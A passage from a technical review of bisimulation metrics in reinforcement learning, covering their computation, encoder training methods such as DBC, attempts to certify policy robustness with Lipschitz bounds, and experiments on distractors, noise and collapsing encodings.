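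Converting the bound on actions into a bound on the loss of return multiplies it by R_max/(1 − gamma), as in the earlier bound for randomised policies. At gamma = 0.99, the result is therefore informative only if the distance d* is below 0.01. In the deterministic case, this requires the best actions from the two states to agree for at least the next 459 steps.

Ignoring rewards can help when tasks differ only in the size of their rewards. In an example by Agarwal and colleagues, the agent must take one action and then another, and each correct action earns a reward. Suppose each reward is 1 in version A of the task and 3 in version B, with gamma at 0.9. In the bisimulation metric, the first step of A is 3.8 from the first step of B but only 3.0 from the second step of B, so an agent at the first step of A that copied the action from the closer state would take the wrong one. In the policy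 similarity metric, the distance between the two first steps is 0.

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that copying the action from the closest state is impractical, because computing d* requires the best policy in the unfamiliar environment as well as the training one. They instead compute the metric on training tasks with known solutions and train an encoder that they hope will generalise.

They tested this on a simple video game in which the agent must jump over an obstacle at exactly the right distance. The 26 obstacle positions and 11 floor heights make 286 tasks, and the agent trained on 18 of them. The table shows the share of unseen tasks solved with each metric and each way of training the encoder. All the agents in the table also trained on randomly recoloured images, and an agent trained on such images without either metric solved 50.7% of the unseen tasks.

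| Metric | Match exact distances | Contrastive training |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-policy bisimulation | 41.4% | 23.1% |
| Policy similarity | 17.5% | 87.0% |

Contrastive training pulls each state towards its closest match in another task and pushes it away from the rest, without trying to reproduce exact distances. The better metric helped only with this kind of training. Bisimulation did worse than no metric because the game gives a reward of 1 per step and 100 at the end, so states equally far from the start have similar future rewards even if one has an obstacle directly ahead.

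If d* is computed from an imperfect policy instead of the best one, its error is at most the long-term difference between the two policies starting from x plus the same difference starting from y. If their action probabilities differ by 0.01 at every step, this bound is at least 2 at gamma = 0.99, more than the distance of 1 that is enough to separate states with different best actions. In practice, the method tolerated much larger errors, generalising almost as well when the policy used for the metric took the wrong action 40% of the time, although the agent itself still imitated the correct actions.

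### The cost of computing the metric

The bisimulation metric can be computed exactly only for small problems. In each iteration, the standard method solves a transport problem for every action and every pair of states. Kemertas and Jepson give a worst-case running time that grows with the fifth power of the number of states.

Suilen and Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, found a faster method by treating the metric as a game. One player chooses the action and tries to tell s and t apart. The other chooses the transport plan, which pairs up the next states, and tries to keep the paired states alike. They prove that the metric equals the optimal value of a robust MDP whose states are pairs of states from the original problem. In a robust MDP, the environment picks the worst transition probabilities from a given set.

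Algorithms for robust MDPs therefore also compute the metric. One such algorithm, robust policy iteration, runs in polynomial time for any fixed gamma. Even if gamma can vary, deciding whether two states are at least a given distance apart is in NP, so a positive answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time.

On Frozen Lake, a grid game in which the agent must avoid holes in the ice, with gamma at 0.9, robust policy iteration took about 12 seconds for 25 states and 314 seconds for 100. The older approach of repeated rounds took 333 and 5,298 seconds. Pong played from pixels has vastly more states than either grid, but neither method finished even with 400 states, which give 160,000 state pairs. Robust policy iteration ran out of memory, and the older approach reached the two-hour limit.

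Checking a proposed set of distances is easier than finding it. The fixed-point theorem that Ferns and colleagues use implies that if applying the formula once raises none of the proposed distances, each is at least as large as the true one. The check can use any valid transport plan, because a suboptimal plan can only overestimate the transport distance. A certifier can therefore get upper bounds without solving for the metric, but it still needs the environment's rewards and transition probabilities.

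### Training an encoder to match the metric

For images, Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, train a network to approximate the metric. Their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), uses an encoder that turns each observation s into a vector z. The aim is for the l1 distance between two vectors, the sum of the absolute differences between their entries, to equal the fixed-policy metric. For a pair of observations i and j, the encoder's loss is

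( ‖z_i − z_j‖₁ − |r_i − r_j| − gamma·W₂(P̂(z_i, a_i), P̂(z_j, a_j)) )².

Here r and a are the recorded rewards and actions. P̂ is a second network that predicts the next vector as a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and a spread in each direction. W₂ is a variant of the Wasserstein distance that averages squared distances and then takes the square root. It has a simple formula for Gaussians, and when two Gaussians have equal spreads, it is the Euclidean distance between their means.

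Training repeats the following steps:

1. The agent encodes what it observes, acts, and stores the result.
2. It draws a batch of stored steps and shuffles a copy of the batch to form random pairs.
3. It updates the policy, then the encoder with the loss above, and then the prediction network.

The encoder update treats the predicted distributions as fixed targets. Suppose two Pong frames have the same ball and paddles but different crowds, and their vectors are 2.0 apart. The rewards are equal, and the predicted next vectors are 1.5 apart with equal spreads. At gamma = 0.99, the target is 0.99 × 1.5 = 1.485, so the loss is (2.0 − 1.485)², or about 0.27, and training pulls the vectors together. As the encoder learns to ignore the crowd, the predictions move closer and the target falls towards zero. If the ball is about to pass the paddle in only one of the frames, the coming difference in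 reward keeps their vectors apart.

DBC does not reconstruct the image, so it need not store the crowd. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) uses the same kind of fixed-policy loss in a model that predicts the future for planning.

Even a perfect fit to the fixed-policy distance would guarantee less than the ordinary metric does. That distance can be zero between states that need opposite actions, as in the example with "left" and "right". An encoder that matched it exactly would give both states the same vector, so no policy acting on that vector could be right in both. DBC partly protects against this because it also trains the encoder through the network that estimates Q-values, and those estimates can't be accurate unless the encoder separates such states. This makes the problem less likely but doesn't guarantee that a particular encoder avoids it.

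The loss also differs from the metric in ways that affect a proof. For example, it uses single recorded actions, while the metric averages over the policy. Suppose a policy picks one of two actions with equal probability, and one gives a reward of 1 and the other 0. Two frames that differ only in the crowd are at distance 0 in the metric, but their recorded rewards differ by 1 half of the time. Minimizing the loss therefore pushes the learned distance between them to at least 0.5.

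Another difference is that the printed formula measures the distance between current vectors in the l1 norm and the distance between predicted means in the l2 norm. Suppose two states each lead only back to themselves, and their rewards differ by 0.01. At gamma = 0.99, their values differ by 1, so their vectors should be a distance of 1 apart. If the vectors differ in only one entry, the loss is zero only at that distance. If the difference is spread evenly over four entries, the l2 norm is half the l1 norm, and the loss is zero at an l1 distance of about 0.02. A small loss therefore does not ensure that the value guarantee holds, and an implementation meant for certification should use the same norm for both.

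Kemertas and Jepson later proved that the value guarantee still holds when W₂ replaces the ordinary Wasserstein distance, because W₂ is never smaller. Their proof assumes that transport costs use the same metric as the rest of the formula, so it does not justify mixing the norms.

The reward also limits what the encoder can learn. If the agent has not yet earned any reward, an encoder that maps every frame to the same vector has zero loss, provided the predictions agree. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) warns that bisimulation encoders may miss features the agent needs for control if the reward is not expressive enough, and that DBC's loss does not guarantee the largest bisimulation relation. The encoder may therefore keep apart states that it could safely merge.

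The loss constrains distances only between recorded observations, and only on average over random pairs. It does not limit how far a small change in the pixels can move the encoder's output.

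## Combining a bisimulation encoder with a Lipschitz policy

A policy with a bisimulation encoder φ also needs a policy head h, a second network that turns the encoder's vector into an action or a score for each action. A designer could train the encoder with a bisimulation loss so that it ignores distractors, and build the head from Lipschitz layers so that a small change in the vector has little effect on the head's output. This does not yet give a certificate, because nothing limits how much a small change in the pixels can change the vector.

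### The chain from observation to action

Let L_φ be a Lipschitz bound on the encoder and L_h a Lipschitz bound on the head. For an observation o and a perturbation δ no larger than epsilon,

‖h(φ(o + δ)) − h(φ(o))‖ ≤ L_h·‖φ(o + δ) − φ(o)‖ ≤ L_h·L_φ·epsilon.

The first step uses the head's bound and the second uses the encoder's. A low bound on the head is little use if the encoder's bound is high. For example, if L_h is 1 and L_φ is 1,000, changing one pixel by one grey level could move the output by up to 1,000/255, or about 3.9.

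Bisimulation training is meant to give a different bound. If the distance between two vectors equals the bisimulation distance d(s, t) between the states they represent, the head's outputs for s and t differ by at most L_h·d(s, t). In the version of Pong with a filmed crowd, two frames that differ only in the crowd have d = 0, so the policy must produce the same output for both, however many pixels the crowd fills. No useful Lipschitz bound on pixels could prove that. But the adversary's budget limits the distance between images, not between states, so the proof still needs to relate the two distances.

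### What bisimulation training does and does not bound

Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, train an encoder together with a model that predicts the reward and the next vector from the current vector and action. Let L_R be the model's largest error in the reward, and L_P its largest error in the distribution of the next vector, measured by the Wasserstein distance. K_R and K_P limit how fast the two predictions change with the current vector. If gamma·K_P is below 1 and K = K_R/(1 − gamma·K_P), then

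d(s, t) ≤ K·‖φ(s) − φ(t)‖ + 2·(L_R + gamma·K·L_P)/(1 − gamma).

This is their theorem rescaled to a reward weight of 1. It means that states with nearby vectors behave similarly, so the encoder has not discarded anything important. Robustness requires the converse, that states which behave similarly have nearby vectors, which the theorem does not guarantee. Gelada and colleagues mention the Atari game Asteroids, where the rocks change colour at random without affecting play. An encoder that records the colours can still have zero error if the model predicts their distribution correctly, and the head could then react to a colour change.

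The theorem also does not fix the scale of the vectors. Multiplying every vector by 1,000 divides K_R by 1,000 and multiplies L_P by 1,000, so the right-hand side stays the same, but the encoder becomes 1,000 times as sensitive to changes in pixels.

Small model errors also weaken the theorem's guarantee considerably. If gamma is 0.99 and K_R and K_P are 1, then K is 100. If L_R and L_P are also 0.001, the second term is 20, so two states with identical vectors could still differ in value by 20 on a scale of 100.

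Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), the method of Zhang and colleagues, trains its encoder to make the distance between vectors equal the bisimulation distance, which would give the bound in both directions. Let m be the largest mismatch between the two distances over all pairs of states. Then ‖φ(s) − φ(t)‖ ≤ d(s, t) + m, so frames that differ only in their crowds have vectors at most m apart. Training does not measure m, because it minimises an average over sampled pairs. DBC stores up to a million steps, which form about 500 billion pairs, and each update uses 128 of those pairs.

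Even a perfect match on every real frame would not limit L_φ. Suppose two pixels always have the same brightness, x₁ = x₂, because the same object covers both. The encoder

φ = x₁ + 1,000·(x₁ − x₂)

equals x₁ on every real frame, so the bisimulation loss cannot distinguish it from an encoder that simply outputs x₁. If an attacker brightens the first pixel by one grey level, the output moves by 1,001/255, or about 3.9, although it only ranges from 0 to 1 on real frames.

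In some tasks, an encoder can match the bisimulation metric only if it has a large Lipschitz constant. Suppose a warning light fills one pixel, and its brightness rises by 0.5 when a fault is about to reduce the agent's return by 50. The states with and without the fault are at least 50 apart in the metric, so an encoder that matches it has a Lipschitz constant of at least 100. A better fit to the metric therefore does not necessarily make the encoder less sensitive.

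The scale of the vectors can also drift during training. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, found that the size of the vectors depends unstably on the reward when rewards are rare. If the vectors grow while the head's bound stays fixed, the whole policy can become more sensitive to pixels. The paper's theory extends the value guarantees to imperfect policies and learned dynamics, but it concerns values, not changes in pixels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, redefine the reward difference so that the metric separates states the usual version fails to distinguish, but their theory also concerns values.

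### Images that belong to no state

A metric between states applies to images only if each image comes from only one state. DBC assumes that the environment is a block MDP, in which a hidden state generates each observation and no two states can generate the same observation. The observations then form separate blocks, one per state. In Pong, a block could contain every stack of frames with the same ball and paddle movements, whatever the crowd is doing. The distance between two observations is therefore the distance between their states.

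If an attacker alters a frame and the result is another possible frame from the same block, the bisimulation distance between the two is zero. If the result is a real frame from another block, an encoder that matches the metric outputs the other state's vector and cannot detect the change from the frame alone. Most altered frames, however, belong to no block. For example, the ball in Pong has a fixed brightness, so the game never produces a frame in which one pixel of the ball is slightly darker than the rest. The metric is undefined for such a frame, and the training loss never constrains the encoder's output for it.

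Noise can violate the block assumption even without an attacker. If a sensor reports a car's position with an error of up to 0.1 metres, a reading of 0.08 metres could come from a car at 0 or at 0.15 metres. With Gaussian noise, any reading could come from any position. In *Generalization Across Observation Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Mahajan and Zhang (2023) warn that relaxing the assumption can break any guarantee about values, because states with very different values may produce the same observation. Noise does not cause this problem if the state can still be identified from the observation.

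If an adversary can change each frame by up to epsilon, the blocks stay separate only if real frames of different states are always more than 2·epsilon apart. This condition is plausible in Pong for an l-infinity epsilon of one grey level, since moving the ball turns some dark pixels bright. The condition fails for a camera on a car, because the car's position varies continuously and nearby positions can give almost identical images.

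Overlapping blocks matter less if any two states that an adversary can confuse are at most D apart in the bisimulation metric. The earlier limit of 2D/(1 − gamma) on the loss from swapped states then also applies to altered images, as long as the policy takes the best action for some state that might have produced the image. Bisimulation training does not ensure that an encoder maps an altered image to the representation of such a state.

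A history of observations may reveal the state when a single observation does not. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) extends the DeepMDP theorem to encoders that read the whole history. Using the whole history also gives an adversary more observations to alter.

Another approach is to remove the noise before encoding. Li, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Causal States Under Partial Observability and Perturbation*, combine a bisimulation loss with a diffusion model, a network trained to reverse the gradual addition of Gaussian noise. The model removes more noise than it adds, to remove the sensor's own noise as well. In six simulated robot tasks, returns were at least 14% higher than with the other methods tested. Their theorem bounds the error in the estimated values under a model of random noise, but does not cover adversarial perturbations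 or changes in the action.

### Bounding the encoder

The most direct way to close both gaps is to build the encoder from Lipschitz layers too, so that the bound L_φ holds for every image, including those that correspond to no state. The Pong policies of Barbara and colleagues are already built this way, with bounds that cover the whole network from pixels to scores, but they use no bisimulation loss.

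The proof then no longer needs bisimulation for small pixel perturbations. The bisimulation loss might still widen action margins by making the encoder use less of its limited sensitivity on the crowd. Testing this hypothesis would require comparing certified radii with and without the loss.

The two training goals can also conflict. An encoder with a bound of 2 can separate the two warning-light frames by at most 1, although their target distance under the metric is 50. The designer could scale the target distances down by 50, but the head would then need a bound 50 times as large to change its output as much as before. Rescaling therefore leaves the product L_h·L_φ unchanged for a given policy.

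The meaning of a Lipschitz claim depends on which distance it uses. In *Block Contextual MDPs for Continual Learning*, Sodhani, Meier and colleagues (2021) prove a limit on how fast the optimal value changes with the context, which describes the task (for example, the friction of a road). They measure context changes with a bisimulation-like distance between tasks, so the result does not bound the effect of small changes in pixels. They write that they did not formally verify their networks because the methods available at the time worked only for very small models.

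### Proving that altered images are equivalent

Another fix is to prove that every allowed perturbation turns an observation into an equivalent one and that the encoder maps equivalent observations to the same vector. These perturbations then cannot change the action, so the head needs no Lipschitz bound.

This is easy if the attacker can alter only a known region, such as the part of the screen that shows the crowd, because the designer can blank out those pixels before they reach the network. But a perturbation limited only by a norm can also alter the ball, and the resulting image is usually not a real frame.

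One could extend each block to include every image within epsilon of its real frames, provided the extended blocks do not overlap, so that all images in a block are equivalent by definition. But training on samples from a block does not prove that the encoder gives the same vector to every image in it. Proving this requires bounding the encoder's output over the whole set of perturbations, using Lipschitz layers or interval methods, so the second repair depends on the first for this kind of attack.

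Mahajan and Zhang render the same state from two camera angles in a simulator and add a loss term that penalises the distance between the two encoded vectors. This encourages the vectors to be equal but doesn't prove that they are. A second term matches distances between different states seen from different angles. Performance fell significantly when they removed both terms.

Guarantees based only on the training objective require strong assumptions. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) shows that when its training objective reaches the best possible value, grouping histories by encoding gives a bisimulation relation. The theorem assumes that the networks can make exact predictions, that the data cover all histories and actions, and that the encoder satisfies an identifiability condition. No finite set of recordings covers every history of camera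 images. The theorem also does not guarantee the largest bisimulation relation, so equivalent histories may have different encodings.

### Statistical guarantees for a learned abstraction

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, use an encoder to build a small model of the environment that a computer can analyse completely. The method has four steps:

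1. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains a policy.
2. An encoder learns to turn each state into a short binary code. The same training produces a finite MDP over the codes and a new policy that acts on them.
3. A model checker, a program that calculates probabilities in finite models, finds how likely the new policy is to reach a failure state in the small MDP.
4. Recorded runs of the new policy in the real environment limit how wrong the small MDP can be.

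The guarantee covers discounted probabilities, which give less weight to later events. The model's error in such a probability, averaged over the states and actions that occur when the new policy runs, is at most gamma·L_P/(1 − gamma), where L_P is now the average total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next code. At gamma = 0.99 the bound is 99·L_P, so it is informative only if L_P is below about 0.01.

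To estimate an upper limit on L_P, Delgrange and colleagues look up the probability that the small MDP gave to each code that actually came next, subtract it from 1 and average the results. The estimate is within η of its true value, with probability at least 1 − α, after

T ≥ ln(4/α)/(2η²)

steps. For 95% confidence and η = 0.001, this is about 2.2 million steps, and the remaining sampling error adds about 0.1 to the bound on the failure probability. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which in its usual form requires independent samples. Successive steps of one run are correlated, so a certifier should check how the samples were collected.

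The estimate also counts real randomness as error. If the next code is equally likely to be either of two codes and the small MDP predicts this exactly, L_P is zero but the estimate is 0.5. The bound on the failure probability would then be 49.5, which gives no guarantee because it is above 1. The method therefore works best when the next code is almost always predictable.

These guarantees describe the policy in normal operation. For two particular states with the same code, the bound on their difference in value includes the factor 1/ξ(s) + 1/ξ(t), where ξ is the share of time the policy spends in each state. A state that occurs once in 10,000 steps adds 10,000 to this factor, and an altered image that never occurs in normal operation makes it infinite. A tester could collect the runs while a particular attacker alters the observations, but the result would cover only that attacker.

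Binary codes could support a certificate for discrete actions. Suppose the encoder sets each bit to 1 if its score is positive and 0 otherwise. If every score is further from zero than a perturbation can move it, the code stays the same, and so does the new policy's action. But this check again requires a bound on how fast the scores change with the observation, which the statistical method does not provide.

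The 2021 method trains the small model by minimising a substitute for L_P, so a low training loss does not by itself establish the guarantee, and the certifier must rely on the separate estimate. *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2024) describes a successor, the Wasserstein auto-encoded MDP, which minimises L_P itself. The paper also introduces WAE-DQN, which trains the model and the policy together instead of starting from a finished policy.

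### A worked example

Suppose a Pong policy's encoder has an l2 Lipschitz bound of 4 for pixel values between 0 and 1, its head has a bound of 0.5, and its action margin is 0.06, as in the earlier Pong frame.

A perturbation with an l2 length of 0.01, or about two and a half grey levels in one pixel, moves the encoder's vector by at most 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 and the vector of scores by at most 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02. The margin can therefore shrink by at most √2 × 0.02 ≈ 0.028. This is less than the margin of 0.06, so the action cannot change.

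Suppose the film shows a different crowd, which changes each pixel value by about 0.12. Over 28,224 inputs, this is an l2 distance of about 20. Under the Lipschitz bounds alone, the margin could shrink by as much as 57. A bisimulation encoder could give a much tighter bound, because the two frames are at distance 0 in the bisimulation metric. If the mismatch m is at most 0.05, the vector moves by at most 0.05, and the margin shrinks by at most 0.035.

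For a change of crowd combined with a pixel perturbation, the two movements of the vector add up. The action stays the same if

margin > √2·L_h·(L_φ·epsilon + m).

| Change to the frame | Vector moves by at most | Margin shrinks by at most | Action certain to stay the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation of 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.028 | Yes |
| New crowd, Lipschitz bounds only | 80 | 57 | No |
| New crowd, m = 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Yes, if m is proved |
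| New crowd and perturbation of 0.005 | 0.07 | 0.049 | Yes, if m is proved |
| New crowd and perturbation of 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.064 | No |

The combination could therefore certify changes that neither tool covers alone, but only with a proven value of m. Testing gives weaker evidence. Suppose 10,000 random pairs of frames that differ only in the crowd are tested, and the two vectors in every pair are within 0.05 of each other. Then, with 95% confidence, at most 0.03% of such pairs are further apart, but an attacker who controls the film could look for one of those pairs.

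### The closest published result

No published method appears to combine a bisimulation encoder with Lipschitz bounds and certify the resulting actions. The closest result is a theorem by Mahajan and Zhang about an agent that expects one camera angle but receives images from another. Their bound on the change in return includes the term

2·gamma·A_max/(1 − gamma)² · L_f·L_φ·L_h·(difference in angle).

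L_f limits how fast the image changes with the camera angle, and L_h limits how fast the action probabilities change, in total variation distance, with the vector. A_max is the largest average gain or loss in any state from choosing one action with the wrong camera angle and all later actions with the correct angle.

At gamma = 0.99 and A_max = 1, this term is 19,800 times the product of the three constants and the difference in angle. With rewards between 0 and 1, no return exceeds 100, so the bound is uninformative unless that product is below about 0.005. Mahajan and Zhang assume that the constants exist and note that designers can enforce them in neural networks, but they do not calculate them for their trained policies.

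Replacing L_f·(difference in angle) with epsilon would adapt the argument to observation perturbations. The certifier would still have to calculate L_φ and L_h for the trained network. The result would bound the return but would not show that any individual action stays the same.

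## Testing learned bisimulation encoders against distractors, noise and attacks

No proven bound limits how much a trained bisimulation encoder's output can change when its input changes, so the evidence for its robustness comes from experiments. These experiments test distractors, random noise and attacks. In the version of Pong with a film of a crowd, the film is the distractor, and replacing it changes many pixels by a large amount but leaves the ball and paddles as they were. Random noise and attacks both shift every pixel a little, including those of the ball, but in an attack an adversary chooses the shifts to do harm.

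Robustness to one kind of change is weak evidence of robustness to the others. An encoder that ignores everything behind the court passes the distractor test, even if changing the ball by one grey level can reverse the policy's action.

In papers on bisimulation, "noise" often means only extra inputs of random numbers placed alongside the true readings, which stay intact. An encoder can then do perfectly by ignoring the extra inputs, so these experiments test robustness to distractors rather than to sensor errors.

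### A comparison of seven methods

In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) compared seven methods on 20 simulated control tasks with numerical observations and 14 with images. They varied the type of noise and background to create 370 configurations of these tasks. They trained each method 12 times per configuration on numerical observations and 5 times on images.

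Two of the methods use no distance between states. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and DeepMDP adds losses for predicting the reward and the next vector. The other five fit the distances between vectors to a metric based on rewards and futures:

- Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC);
- DBC-normed, which also limits the length of the vectors;
- MICo and SimSR, which compare sampled next states instead of computing a Wasserstein distance;
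- RAP, which measures the difference in reward in its own way.

In the numerical tasks, Luo and colleagues appended between 2 and 128 random inputs, with standard deviations of up to 8. In the image tasks, they replaced the background behind the robot with a photograph, a video or random pixels, leaving the robot's own pixels unchanged.

SimSR scored highest in most numerical tasks and RAP in most image tasks, while DBC was consistently the worst. SAC and DeepMDP did well in both settings, although earlier papers often left them out. For these two methods, grayscale video backgrounds were barely harder than a plain background. Most earlier studies trained only on grayscale videos, so their results may be weak evidence of how well a method filters out distractors. Random pixels that changed independently at every step were the hardest background.

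Much of SimSR's lead came from parts other than its distance loss. SimSR also learns to predict the next vector and scales every vector to length 1. Luo and colleagues gave the other methods layer normalisation, which rescales the entries of each vector to a standard mean and spread. The table shows returns out of about 1,000 on three numerical tasks, before and after this change.

| Task | SAC | DeepMDP | DBC | SimSR |
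|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger, hard turn | 178 → 496 | 168 → 926 | 98 → 96 | 885 → 917 |
| Walker, run | 635 → 535 | 348 → 776 | 24 → 343 | 761 → 762 |
| Quadruped, run | 234 → 484 | 381 → 891 | 220 → 291 | 847 → 833 |

With normalisation, DeepMDP matched SimSR without any distance loss. SimSR, in turn, did much worse without its prediction loss.

However, normalisation makes certification harder. Scaling a vector to length 1 divides it by its original length, so if that length is 0.01, a small change in the vector can grow a hundredfold. A useful Lipschitz bound for a normalising encoder therefore requires a lower limit on the length before scaling.

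### Measuring what the encoder filters out

Returns do not show directly whether an encoder ignores distractors, so Luo and colleagues also measured a denoising factor,

(N − P)/(N + P).

P is the average distance between the vectors of two observations that share the same task state but have different distractors. N is the average distance between the vectors of two observations drawn at random. The factor is 1 if distractors don't change the vector, and 0 if changing the distractors moves it as far, on average, as drawing a new random observation.

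To isolate the effect of the distance loss, they let a SAC agent collect data on six tasks and trained a separate encoder on those data. An encoder trained with the distance loss alone filtered out some of the noise. An encoder trained only to predict its own next vector filtered out more, and adding a distance loss to the prediction loss generally didn't improve it further.

A high denoising factor does not certify a policy. At 0.9, P is one nineteenth of N, so a new distractor still moves the vector about 5% as far as a random new observation does. P is also an average, while a proof needs the largest mismatch m over all pairs. Like DeepMDP's theorem, the factor does not depend on the scale of the vectors, so it does not limit how strongly a policy head responds to them.

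Luo and colleagues give several reasons why a distance loss may fail to remove distractors. The most basic is that all five methods build on metrics for a fixed policy, which ignore distractors only under certain conditions. Suppose one action earns a reward of 1 at once, and another earns 1/gamma one step later. Both are worth 1, so an optimal policy may take the first action when the crowd is standing and the second when it is sitting. Two frames that differ only in the crowd are then at a fixed-policy distance of

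|1 − 0| + gamma·(1/gamma) = 2,

although the ordinary bisimulation distance between them is 0. An encoder that keeps the crowd allows the policy to depend on it, and the policy's behaviour then gives the encoder a reason to keep it.

Further gaps arise in practice because the recorded rewards come from older versions of the policy, the learned dynamics are imperfect, and the other losses also shape the encoder. MICo has the additional problem that its distance between a state and an exact copy can be positive if the policy or the dynamics are random. Its denoising factor was low.

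Under the revised metric that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025, as under DBC's loss, two frames that differ only in the crowd can be a nonzero distance apart when the policy is random. This happens because the metric averages the difference in reward over independently drawn actions.

For every method, new backgrounds at test time were harder to handle when they were still images than when they were videos. An agent trained in front of a single photograph never sees the same state against two different backgrounds, so it cannot learn from its data to ignore them, whereas videos provide that variety. Switching to new greyscale videos lowered returns only slightly, even for SAC, but switching to new colour videos lowered them more.

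The ranking may change with better tuning. Luo and colleagues took most training settings from the original papers, where they were tuned for images, and simplified some methods to make the comparison fair. All the tasks involve continuous control, and all the agents build on SAC.

### Newer methods and their backgrounds

Other recent experiments show much larger gains from bisimulation-based ideas. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, from November 2026, tests a method called VIBES on six control tasks in which films play behind the robot, the robot's colour changes and the camera moves. The table shows average returns with background films that the agents had not seen in training.

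| Method | Average return |
|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 |
| VIBES without the adversary network | 606 |
| HRSSM, another bisimulation method | 599 |
| VIBES trained to reconstruct the image | 417 |
| DreamerV3, which reconstructs the image | 277 |
| DBC | 68 |

Two bisimulation methods did better than DreamerV3 and a third did far worse, so using bisimulation does not by itself predict how well a method performs.

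VIBES trains its encoder with two prediction networks instead of fitting distances. One network predicts the next vector from the current vector and action, and the other, the adversary, predicts it from the whole history. If the adversary does better, the current vector lacks useful information, and training pushes the encoder to add it. This explains why the encoder keeps what matters, but the authors state that their theory does not imply that it drops distractors, because an encoder that preserves the whole history also satisfies the conditions. They attribute the filtering to a bottleneck. The encoder produces a mean vector of length 1 and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each entry, which limits how much information the vector can carry.

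They also tested the filtering directly on two robot-arm tasks with photographs of real rooms as backgrounds. For each of 5,000 frames, they found the five closest vectors from other episodes and counted how many came from the same room. If the encoder ignored the room, the share would be about 1%. The share was 8.0% in one task and 5.6% in the other for VIBES, and about 41% in both for DreamerV3. VIBES therefore removed most, but not all, of the background information.

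DreamerV3 nevertheless had slightly higher returns than VIBES on both tasks, although the differences were not statistically significant and DreamerV3's network was about three times as large. A large enough network can apparently encode the background and still act well, so a high return with new backgrounds does not prove that the encoder ignores them.

*JEPA-Bisim* tests planning instead of a trained policy. The agent searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted outcome is close to the encoding of a goal image. The baseline, DINO-WM, plans with vectors from DINOv2, a large pretrained image network. JEPA-Bisim adds an encoder, trained partly with a bisimulation loss, that compresses those vectors.

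In a maze with its usual background, DINO-WM reached the goal in 80% of episodes and JEPA-Bisim in 78%. With a strong colour gradient as the background, DINO-WM's success rate fell to 48%, while JEPA-Bisim's stayed at 78%. Training DINO-WM with randomly recoloured backgrounds raised its success rate under the gradient to 64%. In a block-pushing task with little training data, DINO-WM's success rate fell from 48% to an average of 25% across five visual changes, while JEPA-Bisim's fell from 36% to 33%. Each figure for a single condition comes from 50 episodes, so differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance.

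The bisimulation loss is only part of the explanation. When the researchers trained the image network from scratch instead of using a pretrained one, success fell by an average of 29% relative to its usual level, a larger drop than DINO-WM's 21.5%. They also found that the direction in which the pretrained vectors vary most mainly reflects the background. A separate training term keeps the new vectors spread out in the other directions, so the encoder can discard this one. They write that if the background were not concentrated in one direction, the bisimulation loss would help only partially.

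The loss also leaves out the reward difference, so one model can be used for many goals. Without the reward difference, the metric's formula becomes d = gamma·W. Its only bounded solution is zero for every pair of states, which would allow the encoder to give every image the same vector. The separate training term prevents this.

The omission also undermines the paper's theorem, which bounds the difference in planning cost between two starting points by a multiple of d. If d is always zero, the theorem implies that the cost is the same from every starting point, including the goal, which is true only if every image has the same vector. The printed bound omits the encoder's fitting error as well. The experiments are evidence for the method, but the theorem adds no support.

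### Noise that persists over time

In most numerical tests, the appended noise is independent at each step, so its current value doesn't help predict the next one. Real distractors are usually correlated over time. Successive film frames look alike, daylight changes slowly, and a sensor's error may drift over minutes.

*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, from May 2026, compares how DBC handles independent noise and noise correlated over time. The researchers used DBC's published code in a maze where the agent observes its two coordinates and five noise inputs. After training, they varied one input at a time and measured how much the encoder's vector changed. With independent noise, the vector responded far less to the noise than to the coordinates. With correlated noise, its response to the noise rose significantly, even though the noise still had no effect on the reward or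 the agent's movement.

The authors trace this to the network that predicts the next vector. If noise persists, the network can learn to predict it. Two observations that differ only in their noise then lead to different predictions, and the loss treats the observations as having different futures. In support, they found that the network's predictions also varied with the noise, in a pattern that closely matched the encoder's.

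A small calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose one entry of the vector is c times a noise input, and two observations differ by 1 in that input alone. Their vectors are c apart. If the noise keeps a fraction ρ of its value from one step to the next, the predicted next vectors are ρ·c apart, and the target distance is gamma·ρ·c. Training pulls the two vectors together in proportion to the gap,

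c·(1 − gamma·ρ).

With independent noise, ρ is 0 and the gap is c. When γ and ρ are both 0.99, the gap is about 0.02·c, so the pull is about 50 times weaker than with independent noise.

The true distance between the two observations is zero in both cases, provided the policy ignores the noise. The problem is therefore in how DBC learns the metric, not in the metric itself. Training long enough on this loss alone would still shrink c to zero, but the effect is so weak that the other losses used to train the encoder may outweigh it.

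The same paper reports that its own encoder, trained without rewards to distinguish the effects of different behaviours, remained insensitive to both kinds of noise. The comparison covers only one maze, and the authors describe it as illustrating a conceptual weakness rather than comparing performance. Both encoders received accurate coordinates throughout, so the experiment did not test coordinate errors.

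The researchers also confirmed that the reward limits what the encoder keeps. When the reward depended on only one coordinate instead of the distance to a goal, DBC's vector became much less sensitive to the other coordinate.

### Encodings that explode or collapse

Training can also fail for reasons unrelated to distractors. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong found that DBC's vectors may grow without limit or shrink towards a single point, especially when rewards are rare.

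Both failures follow from the target distance, which is the difference in reward plus gamma times the distance between the predicted next vectors. The environment supplies the rewards, but a network that is still learning makes the predictions. If two observations have the same reward, the target depends only on those predictions.

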